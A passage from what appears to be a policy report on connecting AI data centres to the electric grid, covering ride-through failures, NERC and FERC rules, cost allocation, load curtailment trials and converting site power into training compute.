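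High voltage can also make data centres disconnect, as a larger event in the same region showed. PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States and the Midwest, reports that a mechanical failure took a 230-kilovolt line out of service on 22 July 2026. Data centres drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power, which raised the grid voltage, and a second group drawing 1,099 MW then disconnected because the voltage was too high. PJM's total load fell by 3,779 MW, from 99,984 to 96,205 MW. The two groups had been drawing 4,069 MW in total, and PJM doesn't explain the difference.

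That was 2.5 times the 2024 loss and nearly 4% of PJM's load at the time. PJM took nine of the 30 minutes that NERC allows to bring supply and demand back within limits. The chair of PJM's operating committee said the data centres were disconnecting too early for a fault that the grid had cleared normally.

A ride-through clause therefore needs at least these numbers:

- the lowest and highest voltages that a site must tolerate, and for how long
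- how many disturbances it must tolerate, and over what period
- how soon the load must return to the grid, and how fast it may ramp up

Training could make a disconnection worse. If a fault disconnects some of the racks in a training job, the others soon stop too, because the chips work in step. Losing one building could then cut the load of the whole campus. If the campus were running inference instead, servers in the other buildings would mostly keep working. Neither NERC nor PJM reports that this happened in Virginia, but the risk is a good reason to ask how many buildings a single training job will span.

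### NERC's alert of May 2026

On 4 May 2026, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, the most serious of its three kinds, titled *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). An earlier alert had shown that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for data centres and similar loads. The new alert lists seven "essential actions".

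| Action | Who should act | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transmission planners, planning coordinators and transmission owners | Specify and collect the data needed to model each site |
| 2 | Transmission planners and planning coordinators | Study how much load an area can take, and which faults could make large amounts of it drop |
| 3 | Planning coordinators | Order a new study when a site grows, changes its electrical settings or changes its use |
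| 4 | Transmission owners | Test each site before it enters service |
| 5 | Transmission planners, planning coordinators and transmission owners | Prevent load losses after ordinary faults, and work with customers on ride-through |
| 6 | Transmission owners | Install fault recorders, or get access to a site's own |
| 7 | Transmission operators, reliability coordinators and balancing authorities | Set up direct communication with sites and issue instructions to them |

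The data for the first action include a site's highest and lowest expected power in each season, its fastest ramps, the settings of its UPSs and protection equipment, and its backup generation. Planners should also ask what the site is for, such as traditional computing, AI training, inference or cryptocurrency mining. A site with several uses may need a separate model for each. For the third action, NERC says a change such as converting a data warehouse or a cryptocurrency mine into an AI training site should prompt a new study.

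Where possible, the tests in the fourth action should cover the site at full load and no load, and with the supply voltage 10% above and below normal. The computing equipment should be installed and running during testing. These tests could reveal overly sensitive settings, but a 10% change is much milder than the dips in Virginia, so a site that passes could still disconnect in a real fault.

The alert assigns all seven actions to companies that plan and run the grid. It places no duties on data centres, so grid companies must use their connection terms to get the data and cooperation they need.

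The alert required companies only to acknowledge it by 11 May and report on their progress by 3 August. It states that companies are not obliged to take its seven actions and that NERC won't penalise them for failing to do so. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) says instead that companies "must implement" the actions, but the alert is the better authority because it sets out its own legal effect under NERC's rules.

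The August reports will show companies' intentions better than their results, because companies mainly use the form to state how much work each action involves, whether they already do it and, if not, which year they plan to start. The choices of year include "Beyond 2028".

The fifth action also has a gap. NERC wants ordinary faults to cause no loss of firm load, meaning load the grid has promised to serve, but it excludes reductions that customers initiate themselves. Customers initiated the entire 1,500 MW reduction in Virginia. For such losses, transmission owners need only work with customers to improve ride-through "where possible".

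### Registration and the first binding standards

NERC can enforce standards only against organisations on its register, and data centres are not yet on it. A NERC working group, quoted by the law firm Steptoe, found that large loads pose several serious risks that the companies already registered can't adequately address.

In April 2026, NERC proposed a new category, the "computational load entity". It would have covered loads of at least 20 MW that connect at 60 kilovolts and include more than 1 MW of computing equipment, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). In August, NERC (2026) replaced it with two categories, computational load owner and computational load operator. Ampyx Cyber's *NERC Computational Load Registration* (2026) reports that the thresholds rose to 50 MW and 100 kilovolts at the same time.

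The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC and regulates interstate transmission, set the timetable. FERC's *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026) gave NERC until 31 December to submit the registration criteria and a first set of standards. The drafts that NERC (2026) published in August cover three subjects:

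- CLO-001: connection, studies and modelling data
- CLO-002: operating data and communications
- CLO-003: coordination of protection equipment and monitoring of disturbances

The standards passed their final ballot in October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). They then still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC sent its proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). As of early December 2026, they are therefore still awaiting a federal decision, and no data centre has to comply with them yet.

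Even after approval, the first set of standards won't prevent another incident like the one in Virginia. PJM says the set contains no minimum requirements for riding through voltage or frequency disturbances, and expects those in 2027. NERC must give FERC a plan for the second phase by 1 March.

The size threshold suits the risk of power swings better than the risk of disconnection. The working group argued that several loads of 100 MW may have less impact than a single load of 500 MW. That is plausible for power swings, since separate sites usually run separate jobs that are not synchronised. It is less convincing for disconnection, because a fault reaches every site in the area at once. No load point in the 2024 event lost more than 85 MW, and the average loss was half the proposed threshold. How many of those sites would have to register depends on how NERC's definition of a site combines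 neighbouring buildings.

The 100-kilovolt threshold could also leave gaps. Many large data centres receive power at 13.8 kilovolts from a nearby substation. If the utility owns that substation, the rule might exclude the site, depending on where it places the point of connection. A utility with many such customers shouldn't wait for NERC. It can write ride-through requirements into its own agreements now.

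### Federal rules on connection

The United States has no single federal rule for connecting large loads. POWER Magazine's *FERC Sets June Deadline to Rewrite Large-Load Grid Rules* (2026) reports that in October 2025 the energy secretary asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to consider reforms for loads above 20 MW. On 18 June 2026, FERC ordered each of the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify its existing rules or propose new ones. The orders cover how operators study applications, who pays for new lines, how data centres can share a site with a power station, what services suit flexible loads, and how operators study the generators that supply them.

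All six regional grid operators have filed proposals in response to FERC's June orders, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026), but the proposals differ on cost, curtailment and whether a data centre must bring its own power supply. The law firm Linklaters (2026) points out that the orders place no requirements on utilities outside these operators' regions.

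PJM's plan is the broadest. It covers loads of at least 50 MW at a single location, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026). A register would record each site's existing service, and PJM would study any increase. PJM would also study new loads and new power stations together in a 12-month process. In response to the July event, it also filed ride-through rules for large computational loads.

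Three new services would let a site limit its use of the grid. FERC first required them in December 2025 for data centres that share a site with a power station, and Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM To Facilitate Faster Integration Of Large Electric Loads* explains the order:

- Interim service supplies power when it is available, until the grid upgrades for full service are complete.
- Firm contract demand guarantees a fixed number of megawatts, and the site may not draw more.
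- Non-firm contract demand comes without that guarantee.

Suppose a 150 MW data centre has a 100 MW power station beside it and contracts for 50 MW of firm demand. If the power station fails, the data centre must cut its load by 100 MW. This arrangement avoids the need for more grid capacity only if the operator can make that cut. Holland & Knight report that customers of the new services would have to show they can reduce their load within five minutes of an instruction. A first failure to reduce load would bring a 120-day suspension, and a second would end the service.

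PJM would also limit netting, in which a customer subtracts its own generation from its demand before the grid operator calculates charges. With unlimited netting, a 150 MW site that generates 120 MW would count as a 30 MW customer. PJM would let the site subtract only 50 MW, so it would count as a 100 MW customer. National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation* (2026) describes an exemption for some plants that produce both heat and power, where the load stops whenever the generator does.

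FERC has limited power over curtailment. PJM had proposed that, in a shortage, it would first cut off large new loads that had not arranged matching new generation. FERC rejected that plan in October 2026 because it intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory, according to Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*. It did let PJM start a register of large loads. Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* quotes FERC commissioner David Rosner, who wants state regulators to set clear rules on which customers to cut first. A customer can agree to curtailment in return for faster connection, but it is up to each state to decide the order in which customers lose power in an emergency.

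Other regions propose different terms. New York's grid operator also proposes a 50 MW threshold, but would count sites as one if they are within two miles of each other and close together on the network. This would make it harder to avoid the rule by splitting a project. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which covers a band of central states, proposes a service that would cut a customer's power to zero whenever the local price exceeds $25 per megawatt-hour. A training job on that service would have to restart from its last checkpoint after each interruption.

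### Texas, Ontario and Ireland

Most of Texas has its own grid, run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which was not among the six operators that FERC ordered to act. Texas Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, applies to new loads of 75 MW or more, and the state's utility commission may set a lower threshold. Applicants must pay at least $100,000 for the initial study, show that they control the site, and disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state that could lead them to change or withdraw the project. They must also report their backup generators.

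The curtailment duties go further than FERC's. Large sites that connect after 2025 need equipment that lets the grid cut their load when ERCOT has to disconnect customers. In an emergency, after using its other options, ERCOT can also tell sites with enough backup generation to either run it or reduce their demand. The disclosure duty makes this practical, because ERCOT learns which sites have generators before a shortage starts.

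Texas is also ahead on ride-through. *Unpacking Texas' New Grid Reliability Rules For Data Centers* (Bell, 2026) reports that ERCOT was putting mandatory requirements for large computational loads into effect in September 2026. NERC's standards will also apply there, because NERC enforces them through a regional body, Texas RE (NERC, 2026).

Ontario's draft limits on ramps and oscillations directly restrict power swings. They apply to a site's power draw whatever its workload, but they constrain a training site much more than an inference site.

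Ireland's energy regulator is more concerned with the supply of power. The policy it adopted in December 2025 requires new data centres to provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match the grid capacity they request. New England's grid operator proposes a similar requirement for customers who want firm service.

| Rule | Size threshold | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
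| NERC's first standards | 50 MW at 100 kV or more | Modelling data, communications, protection and monitoring | Awaiting FERC's decision |
| PJM's proposal | 50 MW at one location | Registration, study of any increase, five-minute curtailment for the new services, ride-through in a separate filing | Awaiting FERC's decision |
| New York's proposal | 50 MW at one site or several close together | A new application procedure, with a choice of firm, non-firm and zero-withdrawal service | Awaiting FERC's decision |
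| Texas Senate Bill 6 | 75 MW | Disclosure, study fee and curtailment in emergencies | In force |

A 150 MW site like Meta's would exceed every threshold in the table. None of the thresholds depends on whether a site trains models or runs them.

### Who pays for the connection

A large data centre may need new lines and substations that last for 40 years, but its operator may leave after five. If it does, other customers pay for equipment nobody uses. Regulators can reduce that risk by charging the data centre directly for upgrades, requiring a deposit or other security, or setting a minimum bill.

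SPP's proposal is simple enough to work through. It would spread the cost of upgrades for each delivery point across the region only up to a limit:

shared cost = the lesser of $500,000 × megawatts requested and $25 million

The customer would provide financial security for any excess and pay it off over up to 40 years. Suppose a 150 MW data centre needs $60 million of upgrades. The first part of the formula gives $75 million, so the $25 million limit applies. The region shares $25 million, and the customer pays the remaining $35 million, or $875,000 a year over 40 years before financing costs.

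The limit reaches $25 million at 50 MW and doesn't rise after that, so the largest sites carry the most risk. The limit also gives developers a reason to split their projects. If the same data centre used three 50 MW delivery points, each with $20 million of upgrades, the region would share all $60 million. SPP could prevent this by treating delivery points that serve one campus as a single request, much as New York proposes to combine nearby sites.

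Other regions rely more on contracts. Holland & Knight report that the Midwest's grid operator, MISO, proposes standard cost-recovery agreements with financial security tied to the upgrades, and that New England would add an exit fee. Both proposals would require developers to commit money early and keep paying if they delay, shrink or abandon a project.

States set the retail rates that most data centres pay. In July 2025, Ohio's utility commission approved a separate tariff for new data centres above 25 MW in the territory of the utility AEP Ohio. Each data centre must pay for at least 85% of the capacity it contracts for, even if it uses less, for up to 12 years, including a four-year ramp-up period. A site that contracts for 100 MW but peaks at 73% of that, like the simulated training site, would pay for 85 MW. At an illustrative $10 per kilowatt per month, it would pay $120,000 a month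 for the 12 MW it didn't use.

Such a charge discourages speculative requests and encourages operators to apply for the power they expect to draw rather than the rated power of their equipment. But it can also penalise an operator that improves its efficiency after signing. Giving operators the right to hand back capacity that another customer wants would reduce that problem.

### Electrical behaviour or declared use

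A utility can base its rules on what a site does electrically, such as how far its load swings, or on what the operator says the site is for. One argument for using electrical behaviour is that the utility can check it with a meter at the connection, without access to the computers. Another is that an operator can change a site's use without moving any equipment, as happened at Colossus 1.

The labels "training" and "inference" are also crude. Many small fine-tuning jobs may disturb the grid less than one scheduler that starts thousands of inference batches at once, and a training site with good batteries may draw power more steadily than either. According to Van Ness Feldman, FERC likewise wants new transmission services to reflect the "operational reality" that large loads use the grid in different ways.

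Declared use matters most before a site opens, when there is no load to measure. Planners have to assume a load pattern for the site, and if they assume inference, they could miss swings of tens of megawatts. If they assume large swings at every site, they would make every operator pay for smoothing, even those that run only inference and may never need it.

The two approaches work best together. An operator that declares it will run only inference could skip the smoothing equipment if it accepts a tight, enforceable limit on swings in its power draw. To train a large model later, it would first have to install the equipment or apply for a new study. The utility would not have to decide what counts as training, because it could check with a meter whether the site has kept within its limit.

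| Term of the agreement | Should it depend on declared use? |
|---|---|
| Ride-through | No. A fault affects the power equipment of every site |
| Limits on swings and ramps | No. The grid responds to megawatts, whatever causes them |
| Connection study | Yes. The planner needs the size and iteration length of the largest synchronised job |
| Curtailment | No. Operators can choose firm or non-firm service according to how well their work tolerates interruption |
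| Upgrade costs and minimum charges | No. These depend on the capacity that the site reserves |

NERC's alert comes close to this division. It tells planners to ask about training and inference when they build their models, and it treats a change of use as a reason for a new study, but it sets no separate performance rules for training or inference.

These declarations go to grid companies, and the alert does not give AI regulators access to them. A government that wanted to compare an operator's stated use with its power readings would need separate legal authority to obtain both.

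### Clauses that conflict

Terms that make sense separately can be impossible to meet together. PJM's proposal would give a site five minutes to reduce its load, while Ontario's draft would limit ramping to 20 MW per minute. At that rate, a 150 MW site would need seven and a half minutes to shut down completely. A utility that adopts both rules should exempt the reductions it orders from the ramp limit, or call on large sites earlier.

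Agreements should also limit how fast sites reconnect to the grid. NERC's review of the Virginia event recommends setting ramp rates for this, because a sudden return of 1,500 MW could cause as much trouble as its loss. Sites in the same area may also have to take turns, because separate limits on each site don't cap their combined ramp rate. If ten 150 MW sites reconnected at the same time, each at 20 MW per minute, their total load would rise by 200 MW per minute.

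## How to choose a site and decide which load can be interrupted

Training works well far from users, but a large training job needs a great deal of power in one place, and pausing it leaves expensive chips idle. Operators can move, delay or slow much of their inference. The common rule of thumb that training can go anywhere and pause at any time, while inference has to stay near its users and never stop, is therefore only partly right.

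### What each kind of work needs from a site

| | Large training job | Live inference | Batch inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | One large block | Several smaller blocks will do | Several smaller blocks will do |
| Distance to users | Doesn't matter | Matters a little for most services | Doesn't matter |
| Fast links between chips | Across the whole job | Within each copy of the model | Within each copy of the model |
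| Opening in stages | Hard, because the job needs most of its chips at once | Easy | Easy |

*From Barrier to Bridge* puts AI training at a few dozen sites of up to 10 GW each, and AI inference at hundreds of sites that each draw hundreds of megawatts. Smaller loads are easier to place. A region where twenty substations can each spare 30 MW has room for 600 MW of inference spread across them, but not for a 600 MW training job at one site. The size of the regional grid also matters. A 10 GW campus would draw the equivalent of 6% of peak demand in PJM's territory but 39% in New England's.

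For many text requests, network delay is too small to require a site near the user. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so a site 1,000 km away adds at least 10 milliseconds of round-trip delay to each request. A 500-token answer at 50 tokens per second takes ten seconds, so a user would not notice the difference. The delay matters more for spoken conversation, or when an AI agent makes hundreds of requests one after another.

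Cooling depends more on the racks and the climate than on the kind of work. Nearly all the electricity a site uses turns into heat. Removing all the heat from a 100 MW site by evaporation would take about 3.6 million litres of water a day. Dry coolers use almost no water but need more electricity, especially on hot afternoons, when the grid may also be short of power. Developers often promise "closed-loop" cooling, which recirculates the liquid that cools the racks. The heat still has to leave the loop, so a reviewer should ask whether the site uses evaporation to remove it.

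A site's electrical distance from a generator can differ from its distance on a map. Kim (2026), in *Flexible Training Workloads in Large-Scale AI Data Centers for Transient-Stability Support*, simulated starting training jobs just after a grid fault to absorb power from generators that would otherwise speed up and fall out of step with the grid. The extra load helped more beside the affected generator than at an electrically remote point. Kim assumed that the load jumps within about 0.07 seconds of the fault clearing. In the London trial described below, control software took roughly 30 to 70 seconds to make large cuts, so for now the finding about location is more useful than the technique.

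### How flexibility shortens the wait for a connection

A new data centre in the United States or Europe can wait more than five years for a grid connection, according to Morstyn, Zhou and Whitfield. *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius, 2026) reports that the queue of large customers in Britain grew from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025.

Planners have to build enough lines and power stations to supply a firm connection during the busiest hours of the year. A site can often start sooner if it accepts a non-firm connection, which means agreeing to have its supply cut at times. In Britain, these cuts can reach 100% of the site's demand, and the site is usually not paid for them.

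*Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the US grid could take up to 100 GW of new data centres without extensive new construction if the centres cut their power by about 25% for up to 200 hours a year. The paper calls this far less than 1% of the time, but 200 hours is 2.3% of a year.

Interrupting part of a site's load gives up little energy. A 100 MW site that cuts its load by 25 MW for 200 hours a year loses 5 GWh, or about 0.6% of the 876 GWh it would use at full load. Over five years, it loses 25 GWh. If the operator instead ran the site at 75 MW and waited five years for the other 25 MW, it would forgo 1,095 GWh (25 MW × 8,760 hours × 5 years).

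The 100 GW estimate is national, so it can't show whether a particular substation has spare capacity. Where a local line is overloaded for thousands of hours a year, a site would need to offer to cut its load for more than 200 hours.

### What it costs to interrupt training

An operator can reduce a training job's power use by capping the power of its GPUs, pausing the job or moving it onto fewer GPUs. A cap takes effect almost at once, but it has to cover every GPU in the job, since one slowed GPU delays the rest. Pausing the job or moving it onto fewer GPUs requires a checkpoint and a restart.

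Pausing is expensive because chips cost far more than the electricity they use. At Meta's 1.8 kW of site power per GPU and an illustrative rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, pausing one GPU for an hour loses $3 of computing and saves 1.8 kWh. That is a loss of about $1,670 per megawatt-hour saved, compared with $100 for electricity at 10 cents per kWh. Few utilities would pay enough to cover that loss, so an earlier grid connection is usually the stronger incentive to accept interruptions.

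Slowing a job is less disruptive than interrupting it, up to a point. Lowering each GPU's power limit from 1,200 to 1,000 watts would cut the site's power by about 10%, and it reduced performance by only 5% in Meta's simulations. A 25% cut is much harder to reach this way. If each GPU draws 960 watts and the site draws 1.8 kW per GPU, each GPU would have to draw 450 watts less, nearly half its power, unless cooling and other equipment also drew less.

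Training does not always tolerate a power cap better than other workloads. When Colangelo and colleagues capped A100 GPUs at medium power levels, pretraining slowed more than fine-tuning or inference did.

### How inference can give way

Batch inference is the easiest kind of inference to interrupt because its users already expect to wait. Google first delayed jobs such as processing YouTube videos, then extended the method to machine learning. It reduced the power used by its machine learning jobs during three grid events in Omaha in 2024, according to TechNewsWorld's *Google Grid Deal Helps Sate AI Energy Gluttony*.

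Operators can send live requests to another region. Williams, Colangelo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers*, tested this with two Oracle data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, and Chicago. Each had a 60 kW cluster of 80 H100s running the same 32-billion-parameter language model. When the researchers capped the Ashburn GPUs at 375 watts each, just over half their rating, for three hours, a load balancer that distributes requests by response time sent more of them to Chicago.

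About 10% of the traffic moved, and power use in Chicago rose by 3.1 kW. The first token took about 30 milliseconds longer for requests that stayed in Ashburn. The wait in Chicago rose briefly until more GPUs came into service.

A benchmarking tool generated the traffic that the paper describes as live. Real conversations may be harder to move, because the second data centre has to process the whole conversation again or receive a copy of its key-value cache from the first. The second data centre also needs idle GPUs and spare grid capacity, and its grid may have none to spare if a heat wave covers both regions.

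Another option is to answer some requests with a smaller model, which uses less energy but may give worse answers. Neither Colangelo's team nor Williams's tested this, so its effect on users remains uncertain.

### What the field trials tested

Emerald AI, which sells software for controlling data-centre power, ran the two most detailed trials. Its partners included utilities and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry-funded research body.

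The first trial took place in May 2025 on 256 A100s at an Oracle data centre in Phoenix, and Nature Energy published an account of it in 2026. Two Arizona utilities each set a target for an hour of high demand. The cluster had to draw 25% less than its average load for three hours, ramp down and up over 15 minutes, and not rebound above its earlier level. It met both targets.

Colangelo and colleagues sorted the jobs into four tiers by how much their average speed could fall over three to six hours (0%, 10%, 25% or 50%). The software did not slow real-time inference. The published job lists show how far power could be cut with each mix of jobs.

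| Mix of jobs | GPUs on protected work | Largest slowdown the tiers allow, averaged over all GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 90% training, 10% inference | 13% | 38% |
| 80% training, 20% inference | 19% | 36% |
| 50% training, 50% inference, with inference slowed too | None | 35% |
| 50% training, 50% inference, with all inference protected | 44% | 25% |

If power fell in proportion to speed, the last mix could just meet a 25% cut. Power caps help because at first they reduce power faster than speed. But a cluster with much more protected inference would probably have to send requests elsewhere.

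Across 33 experiments and 212 jobs, no job slowed by more than its tier allowed, but the researchers had measured beforehand how each job responded to the controls. They also measured power at the GPUs. If GPUs use just over half of a site's power, as at Meta, a 25% cut in GPU power lowers the site's load by only about 13%, plus any savings from cooling.

The second trial, in London in December 2025, used 96 of NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra GPUs in a 130 kW cluster. Over five days, EPRI and the British grid company National Grid sent 22 requests, some of them without warning. The software did not know which jobs would start or finish when. According to Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius, the cluster met all of the more than 200 power targets that these requests contained:

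- a 30% cut within 40 seconds, modelled on a 2019 lightning strike
- a 40% cut in about a minute
- cuts of 10–40% that lasted between two and ten hours

In a ten-hour test, the highest-priority jobs kept 98.8% of their normal speed, while less urgent jobs waited. The London results are stronger evidence than those from Phoenix because the researchers checked their power estimates against rack meters. But the jobs were fine-tuning, other training and batch inference, and did not include a live service. Neither trial included a job spread across thousands of chips, which is the hardest kind to slow down partially.

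National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* suggests that the technology could return more than 2 GW to the grid once Britain has over 6 GW of data centres. About a third of the load would have to be flexible. According to CNA's *Explainer-Data centers' 'flexible' power usage could save the grid billions*, most data centres that EPRI surveyed reported that they could cut 10–30% of their peak, so 2 GW looks optimistic.

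Some vendors report much deeper cuts. CPower (2026) announced that a cluster of NVIDIA B200 servers had used up to 75% less electricity while meeting its service commitments, but did not say how many servers were involved or how long the cut lasted. Aurora, a site of nearly 100 MW in Virginia that Emerald AI and its partners planned for 2026, may provide a larger test.

### From trials to contracts

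Google's contracts with five US utilities include 1 GW of demand response, which means it limits or shifts part of its machine-learning work when the grid is under strain. In Terrell's *Google Signs Deal for Demand Response Capacity for Data Centers*, the company's head of advanced energy acknowledges that there is a limit to how flexible a data centre can be, and that only certain locations will offer the service.

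OpenAI has made one of the largest US commitments to cut power use at a single site. Georgia Power (2026) expects OpenAI's planned campus in Effingham County, near Savannah, to need about 3,200 MW, and may reduce that by up to 1,000 MW (31%) when demand is high. In November, OpenAI said it would seek similar arrangements at other US campuses that it develops itself, and would agree on the size, speed and length of the cuts with each utility (Geman, 2026, *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts*).

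These contracts are thousands of times larger than the trials. They show that operators are willing to promise large cuts, but there is little public evidence yet of how a campus of that size performs when a utility asks for one.

### A 25% cut at a 100 MW site

Suppose a utility asks a 100 MW site to cut its load by 25 MW for three hours. A paused server still draws about 15% of its busy power, as the idle servers at the National Laboratory of the Rockies did. If cooling and other overheads fall in the same proportion, the operator has to pause work that draws 29.4 MW (25 ÷ 0.85) to save 25 MW.

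| | Mostly training | Mostly live inference |
|---|---|---|
| Load before the cut | 80 MW training, 20 MW live inference | 20 MW training and batch work, 80 MW live inference |
| Work to pause | 29.4 MW of training, which saves 25 MW | All 20 MW of training and batch work, which saves 17 MW |
| Requests to route elsewhere | None | 9.4 MW, which saves 8 MW |
| Work still running | 50.6 MW training, 20 MW live inference | 70.6 MW live inference |

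At the training site, users notice nothing, but the operator loses 37% of its training capacity for three hours, the equivalent of stopping all training for 1.1 hours. If the site is running many jobs, the operator can interrupt the least urgent ones. If one job uses all 80 MW, the operator can move it onto 63% of the chips, provided the software can divide the work that way. Otherwise it has to stop the whole job, losing three hours of training plus the time to restart. That cuts demand by 68 MW, far more than the utility wanted.

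At the inference site, pausing all the work that can wait doesn't reduce power enough, so the operator also has to send about 12% of its live requests to another region, slightly more than the share that moved in the Virginia test. That region needs servers and power for an extra 9.4 MW of work. Alternatively, the operator could send 18% of requests to a model that uses a third as much energy, or draw 8 MW from a battery for three hours, which requires 24 MWh of stored energy.

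A mostly-inference site can meet the request, but it needs resources that the training site doesn't. The operator should reserve them before signing the contract, because grid peaks often come in the afternoon and evening, when inference services are also busy and have few idle servers.

### Training across several sites

Splitting a training job among several sites would let a developer use smaller grid connections. Four 150 MW sites may be easier to connect than one 600 MW site. Whether this works depends on how often the sites have to exchange data.

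If two sites each hold a full copy of a trillion-parameter model, each must send its gradients to the other in every training iteration. At two bytes per parameter, that is 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits. Sending it would take 16 seconds over a link of 1 terabit per second, which is longer than many whole iterations, and 1.6 seconds over a link of 10 terabits per second. Distance adds only milliseconds, so the link's capacity is the main obstacle. Exchanges within a single copy are far more frequent, which is why developers keep each copy on one site.

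Developers can reduce the traffic by letting each site train alone for a while and then combining the results. If the sites in the example exchanged data after every 100 iterations, they would need 1% of the average capacity. But the two copies of the model diverge between exchanges, and the model may need more training to reach the same quality.

Splitting a job across sites reduces the megawatts at each connection but may not make the total load steadier. *From Barrier to Bridge* argues that accelerators spread over hundreds of sites would partly cancel one another's fluctuations, as in ordinary cloud computing. This is true for independent jobs, but if the sites exchange data in every iteration, their power draw rises and falls together, and the swings add up on a shared regional grid. Placing the sites on separate grids or letting them run independently between exchanges reduces the swing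 on each grid.

An interruption at one site can also slow the others. If each of four sites has to cut its load for 200 hours a year, at different times, a job that keeps all four synchronized slows down for 800 hours, or 9% of the year. If a job exchanges data only rarely, the other sites can continue when one drops out. Using several sites therefore eases local power limits most when the training method tolerates infrequent data exchange, and a developer should demonstrate that it does before a planner relies on it.

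### Generating and storing power on site

A battery lets a site reduce its draw from the grid without slowing any work. The 100 MW site would need at least 75 MWh of storage to cover the whole 25 MW cut for three hours, and it would have to recharge the battery after the peak. A generator can run for longer but burns fuel near people's homes.

Some developers build power plants for their data centres, a trend that Morstyn and colleagues call grid defection. This can avoid a long wait for a grid connection, but a site without one needs spare generators. With 25 MW gas turbines, a 100 MW site needs four running and at least one in reserve. At about half a tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, a typical figure for smaller turbines, the site would emit around 440,000 tonnes a year, along with nitrogen oxides that affect local air. The turbines would also have to follow the power swings of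 any training job without help from the grid, so the site would need batteries or other smoothing.

NVIDIA and Emerald AI (2026) propose using on-site plants as "bridge power" until the grid connection is ready, then using them to support the grid. They argue that keeping these plants off the grid permanently leaves generators underused and raises the cost of computing. Both companies sell products for grid-connected sites, so they may benefit from this argument, but EPRI's chief executive, Arshad Mansoor, also considers private power plants insufficient, for bureaucratic, technical and supply-chain reasons (Semafor, 2026, *Data centers’ new strategy to reduce power crunch*).

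Permits need to match how the operator will use the generators. Regulators often allow backup engines to run only for tests and emergencies, so running them during 200 hours of planned cuts a year may exceed what the permit allows. If a bridge plant becomes permanent because the grid connection is late, neighbours live with its noise and exhaust for much longer than they expected.

### The campus in Effingham County

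OpenAI's Georgia campus will take its power from the grid, in phases from 2028 to 2032. The Georgia Sun's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI will build a huge data center near Savannah* reports that diesel generators will back up only part of the site. Beth Remmes of Georgia Interfaith Power & Light, an advocacy group, said the company had not made clear how large that part would be. At an open house in July, a few hundred people protested outside, and many more went in to ask about water, noise and light.

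That detail affects what the 1,000 MW commitment means for residents. Georgia Power says OpenAI will reduce its power use, whereas CNA describes a cut in the electricity the campus draws from the grid. Slowing the computers would fit both descriptions, but running diesel generators would fit only CNA's. The generators would relieve the grid just as much but add pollution nearby. Over three hours, the full cut comes to 3,000 MWh.

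The main benefit of flexibility for the operator is faster access to power. Data centres traditionally aimed to be available 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. OpenAI's head of energy policy, John McCarrick, told Geman that he doesn't think anyone in the industry still defends that standard.

The utility wants a load reduction it can rely on. Georgia Power says the 25-year agreement will let it invest in fewer new power plants. Over that time, the campus could shift from mostly training to mostly live inference, which would make a 31% reduction much harder to deliver. If the utility has built fewer plants by then, a failure to reduce load could leave other customers short of power.

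Residents want to know how a data centre will affect their bills and surroundings. OpenAI has promised $80 million in community benefits and a yearly independent audit of its commitments, according to CBS News' *Georgia Power gets clearance to serve OpenAI's massive AI data center*. Georgia Power has also agreed not to recover lost revenue from households if a data centre leaves early. But staff at the state's utility regulator cleared the contract, which was not public at the time, without a public vote by the commissioners. Georgia Power promised a public summary within ten days and a report on its large customers twice a year (The Current, 2026, *PSC boosts safeguards in Georgia Power's massive contract with OpenAI*). Liz Coyle of Georgia Watch, a consumer group, said the benefits rest on "theoretical assumptions" (Kann and Swartz, 2026, *Georgia Power deal to power OpenAI data center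 is approved*).

A public summary of such an agreement can protect commercial secrets and still answer the questions that planners and residents share:

- how large each cut can be, how fast it must happen, how long it can last and how many there can be in a year
- whether the operator will slow its computers, move work elsewhere, use batteries or run generators
- how many hours the generators may run, and what they may emit
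- how the utility measures the cut, preferably with a meter at the grid connection
- how often the operator has to prove the full cut in a test, and whether a change from training to inference requires a new one

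## How to convert megawatts into computation and set a threshold

Several AI laws apply to a model once its training has taken more than a set number of arithmetic operations. A power meter can't count operations, so a regulator who wants to compare a site's power with such a limit has to convert one into the other:

operations = facility power ÷ facility power per chip × peak operations per second × utilisation × time

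- **Facility power per chip** is the chip's own draw plus its share of everything else on the site, such as processors, switches, conversion losses and cooling. Dividing the site's power by it gives the number of chips.
- **Peak operations per second** is the most arithmetic one chip can do, according to its maker. An operation is one addition or multiplication.
- **Utilisation** here means the share of that peak a job achieves on average. Language-model training typically achieves 20–60%, because chips wait for data and for one another.
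- **Time** is the length of the run in seconds.

A verifier who estimates the number of chips by dividing a data centre's power by the power per chip has to use average draw for both figures or capacity for both. Epoch AI puts the average draw of large AI data centres at 60–80% of their capacity, so dividing a metered average by the power reserved for each chip would undercount the chips by 20–40%.

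### A run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days

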